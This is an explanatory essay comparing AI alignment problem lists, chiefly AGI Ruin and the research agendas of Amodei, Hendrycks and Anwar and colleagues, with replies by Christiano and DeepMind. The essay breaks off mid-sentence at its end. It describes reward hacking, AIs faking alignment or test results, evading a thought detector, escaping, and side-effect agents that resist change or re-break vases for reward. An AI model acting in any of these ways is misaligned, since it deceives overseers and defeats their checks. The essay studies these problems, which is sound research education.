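# What open-problem lists and lists of lethal difficulties teach newcomers to AI alignment

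## Two kinds of problem list and what they are used for

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, though definitions differ in detail. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, and takes that actor to be the developer. A system aligned in this sense can still fail if it isn't capable enough, and it can do harm if the developer wants it to. The paper therefore treats safety as a separate property. A system is safe if it probably won't add to harms nobody planned or wanted, which depends partly on how people deploy it.

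Alignment is a research problem because developers train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour as instructions. They start from a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, and choose a formula that scores the network's output. Researchers call the formula a loss if low scores are good and a reward if high scores are good. A training program runs the network on some examples, computes the score, shifts the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats this a great many times. The developer ends up with weights that scored well in training and no readable account of why. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021; ML stands for machine learning) contrasts this with ordinary software, which an engineer can often fix with a short patch to the faulty part. A network has no separate parts in that sense, so the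 cause of an error is hard to locate.

The score itself may not fully measure what the developer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. The robot might switch off its own vision and collect the reward while the office is still dirty. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the designer wanted the measure to capture. Even when the score is a good measure, behaviour may not carry over to conditions that training did not cover, a problem called distributional shift. For example, cleaning methods the robot learned in an office may not work on a factory floor.

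Students of organic chemistry learn from a textbook which problems matter and which methods solve them. Alignment has no settled equivalent, because there is no body of methods that most researchers expect to work on very capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two decades on the problem when he wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022; AGI is artificial general intelligence). He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. Hendrycks and colleagues write that researchers recognise that safety matters, but often cannot tell what to prioritise or how to make progress. The field has also discarded some of its earlier problems and taken up new ones.

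People write these lists for several purposes. Anwar and colleagues want to help junior researchers find a direction, and they scale each of their 200-odd questions to the size of a dissertation. Dan Hendrycks, commenting on the 2021 paper in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that safety needs thousands of researchers and that more than a third of the machine-learning community ought to work on it. He saw well-chosen problems as a way to recruit them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, drew up a list of project ideas to plan its own team's work and then published it. Its team, who work alongside newcomers, had the impression that earlier lists had been very useful to people entering the field, though one of the best known was already a year and a half old and partly out of date.

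### What an entry contains

The quickest way to tell the two kinds of list apart is to read a single entry.

A research-agenda list contains problems chosen because researchers can start on them now. Each entry describes a problem, reviews earlier work and suggests something to try first. Amodei and colleagues looked for problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for them. Hendrycks and colleagues follow each "Motivation" section with one called "Directions". Someone with the right training should be able to read an entry and start work.

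A difficulty list gives reasons why aligning very capable AI may fail, whether or not anyone can work on them now. Each entry is an argument that a whole class of solutions will not work. In one entry in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objects to a plan to build a detector for hostile thoughts inside an AI and then train the AI until the detector finds none. He argues that this training favours thoughts that are just as bad but harder to detect, as well as better thoughts. The entry includes no dataset or suggested experiment. Readers use it to check whether a new proposal depends on this kind of training.

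Yudkowsky writes that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, although such entries are easy to mistake for impossibility proofs. He believes that people are not on course to solve these problems in time to succeed on the "first critical try", his term for the first use of an AI so capable that nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards.

### Distributional shift in both kinds of list

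Amodei and colleagues define distributional shift with two probability distributions. Developers train a model on data from one distribution, $p_0$, and then use it on data from another, $p^*$. They have plenty of labelled data (examples with the correct answers attached) from $p_0$, but little or none from $p^*$. The model should still often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it performs badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

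Much of the entry is a review of methods and the points at which they break down. Take speech recognition, with $x$ a recording and $y$ its correct transcript. One approach assumes that only the mix of recordings changes, while the right transcript for a given recording stays the same:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

Statisticians call this covariate shift. Researchers who accept the assumption can estimate performance on $p^*$ from the training data by giving each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings in actual use are. Each noisy training example then counts 50 times (0.50/0.01) and each clean one about half a time (0.50/0.99), so the 100 noisy examples get half of the total weight. As the two distributions move apart, the estimate depends on fewer and fewer examples, and its variance can become infinite.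 A worse problem for safety is that nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption without correct answers from $p^*$, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

Amodei and colleagues propose building a speech recogniser whose confidence remains calibrated on unfamiliar speech, which is a more modest goal than a general solution. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate calibration with the weather. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many occasions, it rains on 70% of them. The researcher trains the recogniser on a standard dataset and then tests it on noisy and accented speech. Its transcripts there may be poor, provided its confidence drops to match, and it must not get worse on the original data. In 2016 recognisers were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions, so there was a visible fault to work on. The researcher can check the results against correct transcripts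 soon after each run and adjust the method. This cycle is called a feedback loop, and it is tight here because the answer comes quickly and clearly. The problem was still not easy, and five years later Hendrycks and colleagues still described calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge.

Point 10 of *AGI Ruin* uses the same vocabulary for a very different situation. Developers train a model by running it and scoring what it does. They cannot do this with an unaligned model that is able to kill or deceive them, because its worst outputs would prevent them from scoring it correctly. They have to train at a level of capability where failure is harmless, and whatever alignment they achieve must then hold in dangerous conditions that training never included. In point 12, Yudkowsky adds that a rise in intelligence is itself a drastic shift in distribution. A more capable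 system has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem may first appear at the dangerous level, or return there after developers have patched it at the safe one.

The dangerous conditions have probability zero under $p_0$, the 2016 paper's notation for the training distribution. Reweighting the training data cannot help, because they contain no examples of those conditions. Amodei and colleagues also consider test data that look nothing like the training data, and suggest that it may then be enough to estimate that the model's error is large. But methods for estimating error without labelled data assume some regularity in the errors, for instance that certain of them are statistically independent. A speech recogniser's errors might satisfy such an assumption, but there is no reason to expect the same of an AI that picks its outputs to look aligned, a case that worries Yudkowsky.

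The entries also differ in what happens after a failure. A researcher whose recogniser turns out to be overconfident loses some computing time and learns something. Yudkowsky argues that past a critical level of capability, failures cannot be corrected and nobody can run the test again. He accepts that researchers might deliberately produce some of the later problems early, in weak systems, and study them there, but he doubts that they can forecast the right problems and find solutions that still work in stronger systems. His argument depends on that critical level existing. A reader who expects failures to stay correctable as systems improve will find it much less persuasive, and results about accented speech would not settle the disagreement.

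### Terms for choosing among problems

Hendrycks and colleagues assess problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They measure importance by how much risk substantial progress would remove. Neglectedness is how little work a problem gets relative to its importance, and tractability is how much progress people can expect from a given amount of work. They consider neglectedness because other researchers may publish the same result first on a popular problem, and tractability because a solution to an infeasible problem may never arrive, even if it would be decisive for safety. Calibrated speech recognition is fairly tractable. If Yudkowsky is right, making alignment hold under dangerous conditions is about as important as a problem can be, but by his own account it is beyond what the field can currently do.

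Priorities are the order in which a person or a field takes up problems, and the reasons for that order. Two people can agree on how important and tractable every problem is and still have different priorities if one of them puts more weight on getting results soon.

Research taste is harder to define, but it is roughly the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are known. A list gives readers its writer's judgements, but it may not teach them to judge for themselves. Yudkowsky, for example, denies that reading *AGI Ruin* can make anyone a core alignment researcher; he thinks that requires the ability to write such a document unprompted.

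### The main lists and their readers

Few of these lists are introductions in the ordinary sense. The list by Anwar and colleagues comes closest. They say they mainly hope to help junior researchers and researchers new to the area, and they write the technical sections at the level of a first-year graduate student in machine learning or natural language processing.

The 2021 list addressed a wider academic readership, which shaped its tone. In June 2022, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, by Woodside and Hendrycks, covered many of the same areas in terms of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They explain that the earlier paper did not discuss that risk in full because much of its audience would not have been receptive. Newcomers should therefore be careful about reading the 2021 paper's calm tone as its authors' estimate of the danger.

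Yudkowsky had posted his own list on the forum LessWrong five days earlier. He tells readers who do not already know what "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" are to look elsewhere. A later edition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked on alignment, explains both. Orthogonality is the thesis that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI is not necessarily kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining control of resources.

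*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers a single branch of the field, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

| Year | List | Authors | Kind | Intended readers | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei and colleagues | Research agenda | Machine-learning researchers | 5 problems |
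| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Research agenda | The academic machine-learning community | 12 problems in 4 areas |
| 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | Yudkowsky | Difficulty | People who already know the basic arguments about AI risk | 43 points |
| 2022 | *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* | Woodside and Hendrycks | Research agenda | People concerned with existential risk | Problems under 4 headings |
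| 2024 | *Foundational Challenges* | Anwar and colleagues | Research agenda | Junior researchers and others new to the area | 18 challenges, with more than 200 questions |
| 2025 | *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | Sharkey and colleagues, about 30 researchers from 18 organisations | Research agenda | Interpretability researchers | 3 groups of problems |

The kind of list a newcomer reads first may affect what they learn about choosing problems. Someone who starts with the speech recogniser will learn to run an experiment and interpret the result, perhaps without ever asking whether the problem was the right one. A newcomer who starts with *AGI Ruin* will have asked that question repeatedly but may still have no idea what to do next. How much either gap matters depends on points that people in the field dispute: whether progress on problems like calibration helps with the shift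 Yudkowsky describes, how strongly a first list influences later work, and whether anyone develops research taste by reading.

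## The case for learning first why alignment is hard

People usually find out how hard a problem is by working on it. In point 37 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a young scientist often starts out optimistic, ignores the warnings of older colleagues, fails repeatedly, and ends up giving such warnings himself. He thinks this is tolerable in most fields. In alignment, he argues, the first major failure may kill everyone before anyone has learned from it, so newcomers who can predict that they will become pessimistic about easy solutions should become pessimistic now.

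This is probably the best reason to make a difficulty list someone's first reading. It depends on a claim specific to alignment, that trial and error will not work when it matters most, and Yudkowsky spends much of the list defending that claim.

### The 43 points and two replies

Points 1 to 9 describe the situation: AI can become far more capable than people, several groups will be able to build it, and nobody can escape the problem by building only weak systems. Points 10 to 36 are technical and cover the gap between safe training and dangerous use, the difficulty of giving an AI a chosen goal, the limits of looking inside it or checking its outputs, and a few schemes such as playing AIs off against each other. The last seven are about the field and the people in it.

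Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard for success is lower than readers often assume, because it requires neither proof of safety nor an AI with perfect values. He claims the field is not on course to meet even that.

Two replies from 2022 help to show which points carry the weight. Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* within about a week, with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. In August, Victoria Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which gives the views of eight members of that team on every point. She picked out the points that drew the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most division within the team:

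| Part of the list | Points | Most agreement | Most divided | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why nobody can avoid the problem | 1–9 | 1, 2, 8 | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 6 |
| From safe training to dangerous use | 10–15 | 14 | 13, 15 | none |
| Giving an AI a chosen goal | 16–24 | 16, 18, 23 | 17, 21, 22 | 24 |
| Looking inside and checking outputs | 25–33 | 28 | 30, 32, 33 | none |
| Other schemes | 34–36 | 36 | 35 | none |
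| The field and its researchers | 37–43 | none | 38, 41, 43 | 39, 42 |

The team agreed most with 9 points, disagreed most with 4 and was divided on 16. The other 14 fall into none of these groups. Krakovna notes that people often accepted a point as worded but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and that it would have been better to score the two separately.

### The argument from the first critical try

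Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to the first critical try. His examples of a dangerous system in point 3 include an AI that can design molecular machinery and pay someone to put the first parts together, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, and thinks that with unlimited retries they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right.

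All four DeepMind respondents who commented on the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try mostly agreed with it, but two also called it misleading and referred readers to Christiano's first objection. Christiano accepts the claim but rejects the further idea that people can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often slides from one claim to the other. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to study, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. Christiano worries that developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

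The argument would matter less if everyone could stay below the dangerous level, which Yudkowsky tries to rule out in points 4 to 7. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Because a weak, safe AI wouldn't stop them, he argues that somebody has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His stand-in example is burning all the GPUs. He doesn't recommend it, but he thinks it indicates roughly how much power the real act would need. He also thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything comparable.

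The need for a pivotal act is one of the weaker parts of the list, and it was among the four points that the DeepMind team rejected most. They agreed that the period of acute risk has to end, but not that a few people must end it with one unilateral action. Christiano similarly objects that aligned AI could lower the risk without any single decisive act, by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the danger convincingly.

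Yudkowsky may also have changed his own position on point 4. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A LessWrong post by "lc", who is not an alignment researcher, cites the book against point 4. The post, *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2026*, also argues that governments could hold off AI development for well over two years if they were serious, because frontier models depend on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. One commenter replied that point 4 already allows for this. Yudkowsky wrote there that restraint by powerful developers would delay the deadline, and that only a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove it. On either reading, the 2022 list doesn't justify concluding that policy is hopeless.

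### What carries over from safe training

Yudkowsky doubts that alignment achieved in safe training will last, mainly because of an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people only to leave descendants. Their intelligence worked far outside the conditions that produced it, well enough to reach the Moon, but the goal did not carry over in the same way, and people invented contraception.

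In point 21 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training can correct the belief. But if it has the wrong goal and still behaves well in every training case, training has no error to correct. DeepMind's alignment team largely agreed with point 16, that training on a goal doesn't reliably give the system that goal, but was divided over point 21.

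Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because people can shape training on purpose, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully at each stage, it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He also sees no need for one large jump from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training as capability gradually rises.

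By April 2026 the gradual picture looked better than it had in 2022. lc points out that developers don't need the methods they used on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4; they need methods that still work after the much smaller step from GPT-5.2. Overall, lc concludes that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. But a commenter on the post gave a good reason not to relax. The danger from an AI may stay near zero over a long range of capability and then climb quickly, in which case several models in a row will look harmless and the next, only slightly more capable, will fake its test results and escape. Developers would see the same run of safe small steps beforehand whether or not such a jump was coming.

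Yudkowsky never says where the dangerous level lies, even though that determines how much useful alignment work people can do before AI reaches it. The 2026 reassessment objects that his argument relies too heavily on words like "powerful" and "dangerous", which seems fair.

### Problems that appear late

In points 13 and 14 Yudkowsky argues that some alignment problems won't show up in safe systems. His example in point 13 is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If we don't know when this will first appear and guess that it comes about halfway through the sequence of problems, then about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive people. Point 14 adds that some problems may appear only in systems that are already fully dangerous, such as an AI that has a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers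 and knows it. Researchers can stage a toy version of this, but he expects that training against it would produce local patches that break in a much more intelligent system.

His concession that researchers could produce some later problems early, in weak systems, comes with three conditions:

- They correctly foresee all the problems that will appear later, perhaps along with some that won't.
- They succeed in producing those problems in weaker systems.
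- They find solutions in the laboratory that also work on the real problems.

Together these make a useful standard for an experiment. A newcomer can ask which later problem the experiment is supposed to reproduce, and why a solution should transfer. A later section covers how well such experiments have done since 2022.

Christiano objects that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance but, as lc notes, Yudkowsky had already allowed for that. The rest of Christiano's objection is stronger. If people fail to solve deception, they die whether or not other problems exist. If they solve it, they can observe the other problems and work on those. So the hidden problems do not reduce the chance of success in the way point 13 suggests.

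That answer works only if the remaining problems arrive slowly enough for people to study them. Yudkowsky predicts in point 15 that a fast gain in capability will instead set off many of them at about the same time. On point 13, one member of the DeepMind team mostly agreed, another was unsure, and a third mostly disagreed and expected demonstrations of the problems to come in time. The team agreed much more with point 14, though members added that researchers can create and study analogous cases in safe settings.

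### How much a success today proves

If all this is right, a method's success on current systems is weak evidence that it will work when it matters. A little arithmetic shows how weak, and what would make it stronger. Let $W$ mean that a method would hold up at the dangerous level, and $T$ that it passes its tests today. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(W \mid T)}{P(\text{not } W \mid T)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(T \mid W)}{P(T \mid \text{not } W)}$$

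Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method starts with a 20% chance of holding up, and that methods that will hold up pass today's tests 95% of the time. If methods that will fail later also pass 90% of the time, because their faults haven't appeared yet, a pass raises the chance to only about 21%. If only 30% of the methods that will fail later pass, a pass raises it to about 44%.

Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about that second probability, how often a doomed method looks fine today. Yudkowsky thinks it is high for the problems that matter most, while Christiano thinks well-chosen experiments can lower it. With the same numbers, a failure today can be more informative than a success. Failing even one of the weak tests cuts the chance that the method will work from 20% to about 11%.

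### Who can use the list

In points 38 to 41, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. Someone who can get funding that way has little reason to attempt a harder problem and fail. He adds that the field cannot recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

Christiano largely agrees with Yudkowsky. He thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards whatever is most tractable without much concern for what it helps with. He observes that in most research, people choose problems that are only just out of reach. Researchers took up alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that the problem is soluble. A student accustomed to assigned exercises may not notice this difference, which is a reason to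 point it out early. Yudkowsky similarly says in point 3 that a scientific education leaves most people unprepared to work on puzzles without an authority supervising them.

Point 41 reserves core research for people who could have written the list unprompted, which is harder to reconcile with using the list to teach. In the two points before it, Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to train this ability or can hire people from other fields who have it. Taken literally, point 41 would mean that anyone who learns something from the list has shown they are not suited to core research.

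Few of his critics accept this. Christiano regards such a document as mostly rhetoric or teaching, and thinks other researchers had no particular reason to write one. He says ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, contains at least ten difficulties of the same kind and severity. About half of them are also on Yudkowsky's list. Most of the DeepMind team didn't think people need to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. One member found it "wild" to imagine otherwise, given how every other research field works. Another mostly agreed with point 41, but thought the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research.

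That last view seems the most sensible one for a curriculum. A reader can use an objection without having invented it, much as a chemist can use a known result. The list offers objections to test a proposal against, and it keeps most of its value if point 41 applies only to a few exceptional people.

MIRI's later edition, last updated in May 2025, is better suited to beginners. It explains the basics and leaves out points 37 and 39 to 42. It keeps the complaint about researchers who pick problems they can appear to solve, but unnumbered and in slightly milder words. The new material includes Yudkowsky's claim that AGI developers put less effort into finding possible faults than engineers put into checking an ordinary bridge. MIRI states in a closing note that the final part is abridged, but doesn't explain why. Overall, the edition keeps the technical argument but drops the suggestion that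 the reader is probably unfit to help.

Newcomers may well come across the original *AGI Ruin* first. BlueDot Impact, which runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, includes an audio reading of it in its podcast of course resources and introduces the reading with the opening of the 2022 text.

### Soares's test for a research plan

A month after Yudkowsky's list, Nate Soares applied the same kind of reasoning to other people's research in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). The main hard bit is what he calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities start to generalise across many new areas, its alignment does not generalise equally well, and many of the properties its developers trained into it break. Soares asks whether each plan would help with this problem if it achieved everything its supporters hope for, leaving aside how likely that is.

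One of Soares's examples is a proposal for truthful AI, which he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. As he describes it, developers would train an AI to tell the truth, then ask it whether it is planning to deceive them and how to fix that. He compares this with a simpler task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice, and in this exercise the AI doesn't even have to accept correction. Soares thinks nobody knows how to build even this AI. Developers could train it to make diamond-like things in many environments, but after the sharp left turn he expects it to do something else, as humans did with contraception.

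Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond. A definition has to cover what is going on in the operators' minds, which omissions are honest, and which translations of an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human terms would be manipulative. So the plan requires solving the diamond problem and then a harder version of it. Unless truthfulness is for some reason especially likely to survive the turn, the proposal assumes a solution to the part Soares wanted solved.

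One of the people behind the truthful AI work replied in the comments that it was never meant to solve the hard bit, but that it might build an institution that helps society deal with alignment later and might attract talented people whose results turn out to be useful. The reply is reasonable, and it shows the limits of the test. Soares can show that a plan does not address one particular problem, but this does not make the work worthless. He says he endorses work on other problems and admires the people doing it. He also warns that his imaginary dialogues probably misrepresent some of them.

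A plan can pass the test and still look unpromising. Soares credits John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, for example, but doesn't expect it to succeed. The idea is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to form many of the same concepts. If that were true and researchers understood it well enough, they might locate a concept inside an AI even after its thinking had changed.

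His rough tally of the field contains:

- about three approaches supported by MIRI that attack a chunk of the hard problem
- one or two others that might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations
- about two that might make a small contribution to safety if other work dealt with the core problem
- at least nine that assume the problem away or try to get round it

His organisation, MIRI, funded or had offered to fund most of the researchers whose work he thought would help, so his favourable judgements are not independent of MIRI's. His count also depends on a sharp left turn happening. One DeepMind respondent thought that unlikely, and Christiano finds Yudkowsky's arguments for sudden gains in capability unconvincing. Someone who shares these doubts could accept the entire count without being alarmed.

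### Priorities, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Soares teach readers to choose problems in an unusual order, asking what would still go wrong if a project succeeded completely before asking whether it is feasible. Tractability is not evidence that a problem matters. Soares thinks most newcomers go wrong at this stage by choosing research aims that have little overlap with the difficult part of alignment. He sees the danger as less "death by problem too hard" than "death by problem not assailed".

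It is much less clear what such a reader should do first. Soares answers that a few directions do aim at the core, and that he would be more hopeful if a hundred different attempts were under way, even if he doubted each of them. This isn't much of a first step, since he also expects the theoretical work he favours to need about a century at its recent pace. In the same discussion, the truthful AI researcher suggested more practically that many more people should spend a little time trying to understand the central problems, go back to work they can make progress on if they get stuck, and keep checking how the two connect.

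Learning first why alignment is hard can also discourage newcomers. A commenter on Soares's essay wrote that Yudkowsky's earlier post about dying "with dignity" had given him and, he thought, many others bad mental health problems for months, and that he recoiled when he saw the word "dignity" again. Someone defending the phrase apologised for the distress and said that it helps some people but that many others should avoid it. We can't tell from one account how common the reaction is. Soares himself calls the problem "normally hard" and says that very little effort is going into it.

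People can also take the problem seriously without accepting the pessimism. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he thinks the existing arguments make that outcome plausible, and that this is enough to justify a large effort to prevent it.

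Deference to one author is the drawback a course can do most to reduce. In points 40 to 42, Yudkowsky presents himself as nearly the only person able to tell good alignment work from bad, and a beginner is in no position to argue. Christiano thinks many of Yudkowsky's considerations are good, but that he asserts them with far more confidence than his arguments support and that his choice of which ideas are important reflects his own interests. Assigning Christiano's reply alongside the list would show newcomers that well-informed people disagree about most of it. Yudkowsky says in point 41 that some of his analysis is certain to be mistaken, and that he is looking for people who can find and fix the mistakes. When a commenter on Christiano's reply mentioned having written out a list of disagreements with him privately, Yudkowsky asked why it had been private and said that people who think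 they have solutions should talk.

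## The case for starting with problems that can be studied now

Someone who accepts everything in *AGI Ruin* still doesn't know what to work on first. Research-agenda lists address that gap by including problems on which a person can make progress now, even if this means leaving out some that may matter more. The argument is that newcomers learn research by doing it, and that a field that waits for dangerous systems to arrive will have no methods ready when they do.

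### What each list lets in

Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, in which designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted their five problems by where the design process goes wrong. Designers may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. Or the system may do damage while it is still learning, or learn too little to cope with new conditions.

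Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly been about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They didn't claim the scenarios were impossible, and they expected their five problems to become more important as AI improved.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted problems that were ready for research, but they concentrated on cases where more capable systems would be less safe, or where the problem would otherwise get harder within the decade. Of the three rules, this one is closest to Yudkowsky's question about what will go wrong later. Their four areas are robustness (coping with attacks and rare events), monitoring (spotting hazards and hidden behaviour), alignment (giving systems objectives that reflect human values) and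 systemic safety (using machine learning to reduce dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks).

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety of large language models would be very hard without overcoming it. Among these, they favoured challenges that were ready for research, relevant to current and forthcoming models, and "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". Their 18 challenges cover the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their place in society. Each can stand alone, so a junior researcher can start with any of them.

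What counts as speculative has changed. The 2024 list includes deception and power-seeking by language-model agents, which in 2016 would have sounded much like the scenarios that Amodei and colleagues set aside. A problem may therefore be missing from an old list only because nobody could run an experiment on it at the time.

### The side-effects entry

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) turns a general worry about side effects into a specific problem that researchers can study. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalize broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. A reward that covers only part of the world leaves the agent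 (the system that chooses the actions) indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major damage for a tiny gain on the task.

Amodei and colleagues thought side effects were worth attacking as one general problem, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

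An obvious remedy is to penalise change. Let $s_0$ be the state of the room at the start, $s_i$ its present state, and $d$ some measure of the distance between them. The agent then pays a penalty of

$$d(s_i, s_0)$$

The formula ignores who caused the change. If someone moves a chair, the distance grows, and the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the chair back or by keeping people out of the room. An agent with this penalty will resist all change, including change caused by natural processes and other people.

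A more careful version compares what happens under the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with what would happen under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, such as standing still. The visitor moves the chair in both cases, so the robot is no longer penalized for it. But it isn't always clear what counts as passive. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Designers could instead start from a policy they know to be safe but inefficient, and try to improve it. The distance measure is also a problem because it depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan could be described as an unchanging object or as a constant stream of changes.

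The entry also considers penalising the power to do damage. People might prefer a cleaning robot not to take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there. Information theory has a measure of an agent's potential influence, called empowerment:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's future action and $S'$ is the state that follows. $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with the key has more.

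Amodei and colleagues then show that a penalty on empowerment would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world rather than how much it changes the world. Suppose an agent can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. With two options, the resulting state can reveal at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit about its choice, the same as for a desk lamp switch. If an agent instead has 1,024 harmless moves to choose from, and someone writes down exactly which one it makes, its empowerment is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, although it has hardly affected anything. An agent could also lower its empowerment by smashing a vase now, because it would no longer have the option of smashing it later.

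"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also briefly suggests other ways to avoid side effects. An agent might learn a general penalty for side effects from many tasks, or be uncertain about its own reward and assume that random changes are usually bad. It might also learn what other people want, since side effects that everyone likes don't need to be prevented. The paper describes all of these ideas as preliminary.

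### Choosing what to leave out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a small experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a toy world full of obstacles, such as vases, without being told to avoid them. The researcher changes the layout at random each time but keeps the goal the same, then tests whether an agent with a general penalty on side effects learns to avoid the obstacles. If it does, the researcher moves on to more realistic environments and eventually to completely new applications.

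This setup leaves out almost everything about a real office but keeps what makes the problem hard, which is that the reward has no term for the hazards. A student who simplified it further by adding a penalty for broken vases would get an agent that avoids vases, but would learn nothing about side effects. The random layouts also keep the problem hard, because an agent could otherwise memorise one safe route.

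The entry also teaches a way of criticising ideas, which is to propose a measure and then look for a case where it fails to track what it was meant to capture. The power button example takes a minute to understand and rules out the simplest empowerment penalty without any code. Yudkowsky criticises whole research programmes in a similar way, but a beginner can check every step of the button example.

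### From vases to coding agents

Two years later a group at DeepMind took up the problem. It was led by Victoria Krakovna, who later compiled her colleagues' opinions of *AGI Ruin*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two separate choices. The baseline is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, and the deviation measure says how to calculate the difference from it. At each step the agent receives

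$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, an agent will go round a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette as well.

They tested these choices in tiny grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three deviation measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this resistance to change.

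A baseline in which the agent never acts fixed the sushi problem but caused a new one. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. With many versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase also breaks if the agent never acts. Krakovna and her co-authors solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed damage.

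The deviation measure needed work too. A simple choice is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but any irreversible action then brings the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all possible states:

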